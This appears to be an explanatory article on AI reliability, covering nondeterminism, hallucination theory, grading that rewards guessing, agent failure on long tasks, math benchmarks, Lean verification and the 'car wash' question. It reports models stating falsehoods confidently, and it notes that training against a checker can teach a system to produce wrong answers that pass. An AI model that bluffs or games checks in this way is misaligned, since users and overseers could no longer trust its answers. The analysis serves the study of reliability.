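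Training on human ratings doesn't always make a model worse at following prohibitions. If raters see the prohibition next to the answer and mark down answers that break it, the training teaches the model to comply. Habits of style are also fairly easy to remove. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that began too many answers with "Certainly". Developers can fix this with a single test for the word, because dropping it hardly affects a model's other scores. The em dash seems to be a similar case, which would explain why it was a stubborn problem in GPT-4.1 but was gone in GPT-5.4.

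### Why the same prompt gives different answers

The obvious reason a model succeeds on one run and fails on the next is that the software draws tokens at random. Developers can turn this off by setting the temperature parameter to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He at Thinking Machines (September 2025), explains why.

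Floating-point arithmetic rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

When a language model produces text, the order in which a graphics chip's parallel cores finish their shares of a sum does not affect the result. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on one chip, gave identical results to the last bit. The finishing order may change each time, and engineers often blame it for differences between runs, but it is mostly irrelevant here.

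A model can answer the same request differently depending on how many other people are using the server. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and to keep the chip busy, the software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches. It therefore adds the same numbers in a different order at quiet and busy times, and the resulting rounding differences slightly change the probabilities of the next token. This matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Rounding can then change which one ranks first, and the model continues from a different text.

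Thinking Machines tested this by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change also made the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two repeatable versions.

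The variation did no harm here because both birthplaces are correct, but it can elsewhere. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips also change a model's responses, and that the effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. A rounding difference in an early token can change the line of reasoning and sometimes the final answer.

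A repeatable answer is not necessarily correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Kalai, gave three different wrong dates. A perfectly repeatable system would have given the same wrong date each time, which is arguably worse for the user because the disagreement was a clue that something was wrong.

Full repeatability makes p either 0 or 1 for any exact prompt, so pass@1, pass@k and pass^k all become equal. Consistency improves but the average does not, and retrying after a failure becomes useless. The method also doesn't ensure that the answer will stay the same if a user changes the prompt, even by adding a comma.

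### Why models state falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, prove that a pretrained model will tend to produce some falsehoods even if every statement in its training text is true.

The proof compares writing statements with the easier-looking job of sorting them. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and some erroneous. The "Is-It-Valid" test draws half its items from the training distribution and half at random from the errors, and asks which are which. Any language model can serve as a sorter: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

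rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does.

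A sorter can make two kinds of mistake, and both lead to false output. If it labels an error as valid, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and will produce it at least that often. If it labels a valid statement as an error, the model has given too little probability to something true. A calibrated model still puts about as much probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, where |V| is the number of valid statements, so errors must make up the rest.

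Standard pretraining keeps δ small. If the model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training searches for improvements of that kind.

The result matters most for facts with no pattern behind them. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a sorter that has never seen the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this will happen using Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The exact bound is a little lower because it subtracts one term that shrinks as the training text grows, another that is small when each question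 has many possible wrong answers, and δ.

Some other falsehoods occur because the model represents a real pattern badly. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. It receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, writes the word out letter by letter and counts correctly. Tokenization explains this kind of failure rather well, and R1's success shows that a change of method can fix it.

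The theorem applies to pretrained models, but companies sell models that have been through post-training. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. The theorem allows this because the program would be badly calibrated as a model of text. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4 showed good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (the part of post-training that rewards good answers) and worse calibration after it.

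Such a program would also be of little use to anyone who wanted an essay. Other theorists, whose work Kalai and colleagues discuss, have proved that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. So a language model can avoid every falsehood, but perhaps only if it can no longer do much of what people want it for.

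### How grading rewards guessing

Models can learn to say "I don't know", but they often answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can earn a point but can't lose one. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way, including IFEval, which tests instruction following. The tenth allowed partial credit for uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

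Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. (The paper prints two, but its formula gives three.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

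Two hypothetical models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. On the other 30, their best guess is right a fifth of the time. One model always guesses on those 30, and the other abstains.

| Deduction for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Score if it always guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76 | 70 |
| 1 | 50% | 52 | 70 |
| 3 | 75% | 4 | 70 |
| 9 | 90% | −140 | 70 |

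If wrong answers lose no points, the model that guesses looks better, even though it gave 24 false answers and the other model gave none. A developer who picks the version with the highest score will pick the one that guesses.

The calculation is sound, but it doesn't show that grading is the main reason commercial models hallucinate. Showing that would require training otherwise identical models under the two schemes and comparing them, whereas the paper contains a proof about incentives and a survey of benchmarks. Developers also choose what to reward in their own training, so they could reward abstention regardless of the public benchmarks and accept lower rankings.

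Kalai and colleagues concede several limits. Their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" treat a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is wrong throughout. The categories also leave out some ways of expressing doubt, such as omitting a dubious detail or asking a question. A search engine helps, but the model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing. The proposal also requires the model's behaviour to track its real chance of being right, which they say existing models may or may not manage.

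For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays in response to the request, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." A model can follow the formatting instruction by producing four digits and a hyphen. To answer only if it knows, it would also need a usable measure of its own uncertainty and a tendency to act on it. Right-or-wrong grading gives developers little reason to train that tendency.

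### Why long tasks fail more often

A small chance of failure at each step becomes a large one over a long enough task. Suppose an agent's task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the result. The agent's chance of finishing is then p^n, which falls to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
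|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

If an agent's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, it can complete tasks ten times longer at the same 50% success rate, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship between step accuracy and task length to argue that shrinking gains on short tests can accompany exponential growth in the length of the tasks models complete. The relationship therefore doesn't support the view that agents will always be bad at long tasks, but it does imply that they need extremely high accuracy on each step.

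It is hard to say what counts as a step in a task. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided this problem by measuring a task by the time a skilled person would need for it. He used the hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. Here, the hazard rate is the risk of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. If it has a constant value λ, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is e^(−λt). Doubling the length of the task then squares the chance of success, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

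The half-life is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon at any other success rate q follows from it:

horizon at q = (50% horizon) × ln(q)/ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is thus 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.014 times the 50% horizon. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of a little over three hours 80% of the time, tasks of just under nine minutes 99% of the time, and 52-second tasks 99.9% of the time. Horizons would have to double about six times for the 99% horizon to reach today's 50% horizon.

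Ord based the model on horizons that the research organisation METR had measured. The model fitted them about as well as METR's own more complicated curve. He took this as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

The constant-hazard model would not hold if agents could recover from their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Its effective failure rate is 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Human results in the same data seem to fit this pattern. People succeeded at about half of the 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord noted that mixing stronger and weaker people could produce the same result. An unnoticed error, however,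 stays in the agent's text and files and may mislead it later, which would make the hazard rise as the task went on.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can make the risk of failure, or hazard, seem to fall as a task goes on, even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate at one hour, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate, so overall success at one hour is 50%. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard, success would be 84% at 15 minutes and 25% at two hours. The mixture instead averages 77% at 15 minutes and 41% at two hours. The two-hour average is higher because the easy tasks still succeed 81% of the time.

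In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the claim that AI agents have a constant hazard, meaning that their risk of failing at any moment, if they haven't failed already, stays the same throughout a task. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve for the chance of success on a task of length t, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

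A falling hazard raises the success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon but lowers it on shorter ones, where a user could hope for high reliability. With k at 0.6, the agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon has a 99% horizon of about half a minute, compared with nearly nine minutes under a constant hazard. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, and Ord reports that it gives 99% horizons 20 times longer, though he calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

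Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that we cannot even infer from the fitted curves that the hazard falls. When k is below 1, differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same curve whether the hazard within each task falls, stays constant or rises. To distinguish these cases, Zhao proposes running each task more than once. If the hazard is constant, the probability that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the probability that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. In the mixture above, both probabilities are (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41%. Two successes at one hour are more likely than one success at two hours if the hazard rises within tasks, and less likely if it falls.

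Zhao applied the method to METR's records of individual runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the average hazard for the five strongest models appeared to rise at least some of the time. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its human working times. The calculation assumes that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty, which cannot be confirmed from the data, so an apparent rise may only mean that longer tasks are harder per minute. It is therefore unclear whether today's agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Repeated runs of one task at several lengths would help settle this.

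### Why theory cannot supply failure rates

Each of these explanations depends on a number that has to be measured. If a model avoided the dash with probability 0.9999 at each place instead of 0.99, the same mechanism would leave 99.6% of its pages clean. The rate of false birthdays depends on the training text, which outsiders can rarely inspect, and on post-training, to which the theorem does not apply.

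Measured error rates also can't safely be combined by multiplying them. If a model makes a certain mistake once in 100 answers, two copies can both make it more often than the once in 10,000 that multiplication predicts, because their errors may not be independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. It also points out that a count of incidents is not a rate unless somebody has recorded how much people used the system.

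Theory gives good reason to expect models to break more rules in long texts than in short ones, and to invent birthdays more often for obscure people than for Einstein. Tests are needed to find out how often a particular product makes either mistake.

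## Tests of the hardest problems, and what checking adds

To find the upper limit of what AI systems can do, testers give them problems that defeat most experts. Many of these tests use mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether an answer is right. One is FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which reported at first that models solved less than 2% of the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, the problems are original, so they should not have been in a model's training data, and most have a final answer that a computer can check.

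The hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems no longer distinguish the best models.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If an answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong, so the early scores may have been too low. But even if 42% of the Tier 4 keys had been wrong, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved only about 9% of the problems with correct keys, so the errors explain very little of the rise. OpenAI paid for the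 creation of these tiers, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* discloses, which is a reason to look at other tests too.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to try things, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The test also compares the number of actions a player needs with the number used by the median person who completed the same level, so a model that stumbles on the solution after hundreds of moves gets little credit.

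Astra's score depended on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model works out before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
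| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier work they preserve. On the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. If the model worked out a rule ten moves ago and didn't write it down, it may have to work it out again. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These also preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compact long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

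OpenAI had complained about this before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described how retained reasoning and compaction affected the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six with both settings on. The adapter also saves money. Astra's 99.9% score with it cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its 62.7% score without it.

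Both scores are legitimate, but they shouldn't be compared with each other. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter measures what Astra can do with its maker's own software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated contrast between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% mixed the two, and admits that TNW had printed it as well. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gap. A few months earlier, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

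With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format and a definite goal. Their rules are deterministic, so a plan that works once will work again from the same position, which isn't true of dealing with customers. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, where Astra missed more than a third of the available score.

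### Problems that nobody had solved

Somebody knew FrontierMath's answers and the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games before the test. Open research problems avoid this, since there is no solution for a model to have memorised, but they have led to some embarrassing claims. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems, did not know about.

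Later successes were real, but it was hard to know how common they were. When OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026, it said each advance had cost under $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison noted that there was no word on how many problems remained unsolved after $2,000 had been spent on them (Willison's link blog for 1 August). Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", meaning that they report the successes but not the number of attempts.

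For their own test, Bloom chose 68 open conjectures (a few of them parts of one problem) that he considered especially interesting and difficult, and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68, and the four other models tested solved none.

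Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but Epoch did not count it because it cost $405. Erdős had posed this conjecture by 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Doubling each time makes the largest number grow quickly, and Erdős conjectured that no other method could make it smaller by more than a constant factor. Astra showed that, for any constant factor, some sets do better.

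Epoch also made extra attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), it solved problem 74 in all six attempts, problem 126 in all four, problem 1 in two out of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one out of three each. Astra was therefore reliable on some research problems and erratic on others, much as GPT-4o was on the shop tasks of *τ-bench*. Adamczewski and Bloom think the six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct arguments.

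Most of the remaining conjectures had between two and five attempts each, 172 in total, and every attempt failed. If the attempts were independent, this puts Astra's average success rate on those problems below about 2%. But a few failures on one conjecture don't show that Astra can't solve it, since a system with a one-in-three chance per attempt would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

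The test may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because the model has to translate its argument into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to rebuild an existing theorem from first principles. The 3% score also covers only one model on a fixed budget, and other systems had already solved more of the conjectures. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through a large release by OpenAI that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

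### Why an unreliable system can give dependable results

Astra failed on 66 of 68 conjectures in the benchmark run, but mathematicians can rely on the two solutions it submitted because they passed a strict check.

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, a the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

chance that an accepted answer is right = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

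Suppose a system is right 30% of the time and the checker accepts every right answer. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are right and 700 are wrong. A strict checker that accepts 0.1% of wrong answers lets through 0.7 of them on average, so about 99.8% of accepted answers are right. A loose checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers lets through 140, so only 68% of accepted answers are right, although the system is equally unreliable in both cases.

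The result also depends on how hard the problem is for the system:

| System's success rate | Accepted answers that are right, strict checker | Accepted answers that are right, loose checker |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 98% |
| 30% | 99.8% | 68% |
| 3% | 97% | 13% |

With easy work, the loose checker hardly matters. With hard work it is nearly useless, because most of what it accepts is wrong.

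A strict checker also makes it safe to retry. At a 30% success rate, the user needs a little over three attempts on average to get an accepted answer, so pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) is the useful measure. Retrying with a loose checker is risky. If the system can't solve the problem at all, the loose checker has an 89% chance of accepting a wrong answer within ten attempts, compared with only 1% for the strict one. With a strict checker, the user gets either a right answer or no answer, and must be able to accept having no answer.

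This arithmetic assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of each other, which is doubtful if the checker is a second copy of the same model. Training a system to get past a checker may also raise b, because the system can learn to produce wrong answers that pass.

Early attempts at research-level proofs show why AI models' answers need checking. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, consisted of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI's chief scientist believed that at least six of his company's own attempts were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of those. In a second round, thirty referees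 graded 39 submissions, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Refereeing is a good check, but the organisers need another pool of referees for every new system.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean comes close to the strict checker in the example. For the Erdős test, a program called Comparator compiles the submitted proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly the stated conjecture. It rejects a proof that leaves a gap, assumes the result as an extra axiom, or changes a definition to make the conjecture trivial. People still have to trust Comparator, its isolation from the model, and Lean's kernel (the core program that checks each step). They also have to trust that the Lean statement means the same as the original conjecture. AI translated 18 of the 68 statements, which Bloom then reviewed. The 0.1% in the example is invented, but Epoch expects wrong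 acceptances to be exceedingly rare.

A Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that an accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave Astra a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. Lean's check couldn't detect that this was not the argument they had asked for.

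Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026 the company announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. One estimate in the Navier–Stokes paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Because the paper and the code differ, the paper needs its own review.

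Mathematicians also need to understand a proof. Those interviewed by NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the proof was technically correct, but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. If no one understands a proof, it settles the question but doesn't give mathematicians the methods they hoped to gain from answering it.

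### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts contain claimed full or partial solutions to open problems across mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI said the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answered one problem, the model produced a publishable claim for about 9% of them. This figure is rough because some claims are partial, some may be wrong, and OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results. It also cannot be compared with Astra's 3% on the Erdős set, since the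 problems and budgets differ.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company revised 14 more. Accounts differ on who caught the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while later coverage credits outside experts.

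Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) have been withdrawn, but the error rate is unknown because the other 719 have not all been checked. By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Outsiders can rerun those proofs without trusting OpenAI, though they still have to confirm that each Lean statement matches the claim in the paper. People have to check the other results themselves, and there are few readers for so many specialised papers. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

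Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. That seems a reasonable summary as of early December. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

OpenAI handled its next results more cautiously. In late October it claimed a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computing problems must take to solve, and a proof about how waves concentrate. It published both with Lean versions, and the experts examining the disproof include two of the researchers who first formulated the hypothesis, as Mediafax reports. A third result, a 1,147-page proof in quantum physics, remains unpublished while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. They have said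 they want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

### Work that is harder to check

Most tasks people give AI have no equivalent of Lean to verify the answer. Suppose a tenant asks a model to summarise a 40-page lease, and a colleague checks that the summary makes sense and that the clauses it cites exist. This check will catch an invented clause but not an omitted one, such as an automatic renewal with a short notice period. To catch the omission, somebody has to read the lease, and by then the summary has saved little time.

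If such a check accepts one wrong summary in five, the loose column of the table applies. Accepted summaries would then be right 98% of the time if the model gets 90% of summaries right, and 68% of the time if it gets 30% right. The tenant doesn't know which model she has, because the Erdős and FrontierMath scores don't measure how often a model summarizes leases correctly.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes AI's contributions to research mathematics as "an existence proof". One verified solution shows that a system has a capability, even after many failures, so critics who said that language models could never do original mathematics were wrong. But Astra's proof of problem 126 in the benchmark run took 16 hours and cost $247, and the agent could test its drafts in Lean before submitting one. The tenant gets one draft, usually within minutes, and has no way to tell whether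 it is correct.

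## Tests of simple questions and simple instructions

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kevin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. They were wrong because Kevin needed his car at the car wash. The question went viral. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, AI sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

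### Asking the car wash question repeatedly

Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models, asked 53 models the question. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 answered "walk" when asked once. The 11 that answered "drive" included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, but not the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Opper then asked each model ten more times.

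| Right answers out of ten | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The single run had overstated the reliability of some models and understated that of others. Only five of the 11 models that passed it were right every time in the longer test. Perplexity's Sonar passed the single run but then failed all ten times, while GLM-4.7 failed the single run but then got six out of ten.

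A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly would still fail ten runs in a row about 35% of the time, so Wunderlich goes too far in concluding that the right answer is inaccessible to the 33 models that scored zero. A perfect score is also weak evidence of general ability, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, got ten out of ten.

Opper also had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". That is about as good as GPT-5, and only seven of the 53 models did better. The blogger chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test*, had thought that any adult who had ever been to a car wash would answer correctly in under a second. Some participants probably clicked without reading, but that would explain all the wrong answers only if 57% of participants had picked at random and everyone else had said "drive".

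The text around the question can matter as much as the choice of model. A small team came across the problem because its interview-coaching product answered "drive" when every plain model it tried answered "walk". The product's prompt contained a structured reasoning framework called STAR. The team's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the framework on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With STAR alone, the model recommended driving in all 100 runs. With STAR inside two longer prompts, it recommended driving in six of 20 runs for one prompt and none of 20 for the other. Whether Sonnet 4.6 can answer the car wash question therefore depends on the rest of the prompt.

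### Right answers for the wrong reason

In the condition with six right answers, seven replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those recommended driving. The other four right answers didn't include that reason. Sonar's one right answer in Opper's test had an even odder justification, that driving 50 metres pollutes less than walking because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy.

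Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model might say "drive" because it has noticed the problem, or because it treats driving as the safe answer to any such question. To distinguish the two, they change one fact so that the hidden condition no longer applies. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. Let p_A be the chance that the model chooses the more laborious action (driving, in this case) when the condition applies, and p_R the chance that it does so when the condition is gone. Their measure is

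selectivity = p_A − p_R

A model that always says "drive" has a perfect p_A and a selectivity of zero.

For their main test, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. The two questions in each pair differ by a word or two; for example, one asks about moving a couch and the other about moving a lamp. They kept a pair only if human raters largely agreed on both answers. Ten models answered each question seven times.

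| | Laborious action, condition applies | Laborious action, condition removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth on the paired test because it took needless precautions nearly one time in five. It would have come first on a test made only of trap questions. The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions.

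The researchers also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open models, whose probabilities can be read directly. They compared each model's preference for walking with its preference in a question about going to a coffee shop. Plotted against distance, the two preferences formed curves of much the same shape, with the car wash curve shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models switched from walking to driving somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres, whereas they would have preferred driving at every distance if the need to bring the car had decided the answer.

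The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving throughout, but only because it gave walking a low probability for any trip, even to a coffee shop ten metres away. When Opper asked the same model for a choice with a written reason, it chose "drive" one time in ten. The unstated condition thus shifts the probabilities, much like a ban on em dashes, but not always far enough to change the output.

The car wash question is also close to the hardest question of its kind. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on a broader set of questions with hidden conditions, and the models chose correctly 84.2% of the time on average. The average was 61.5% when the condition was that an object had to be present, as the car must be at the car wash.

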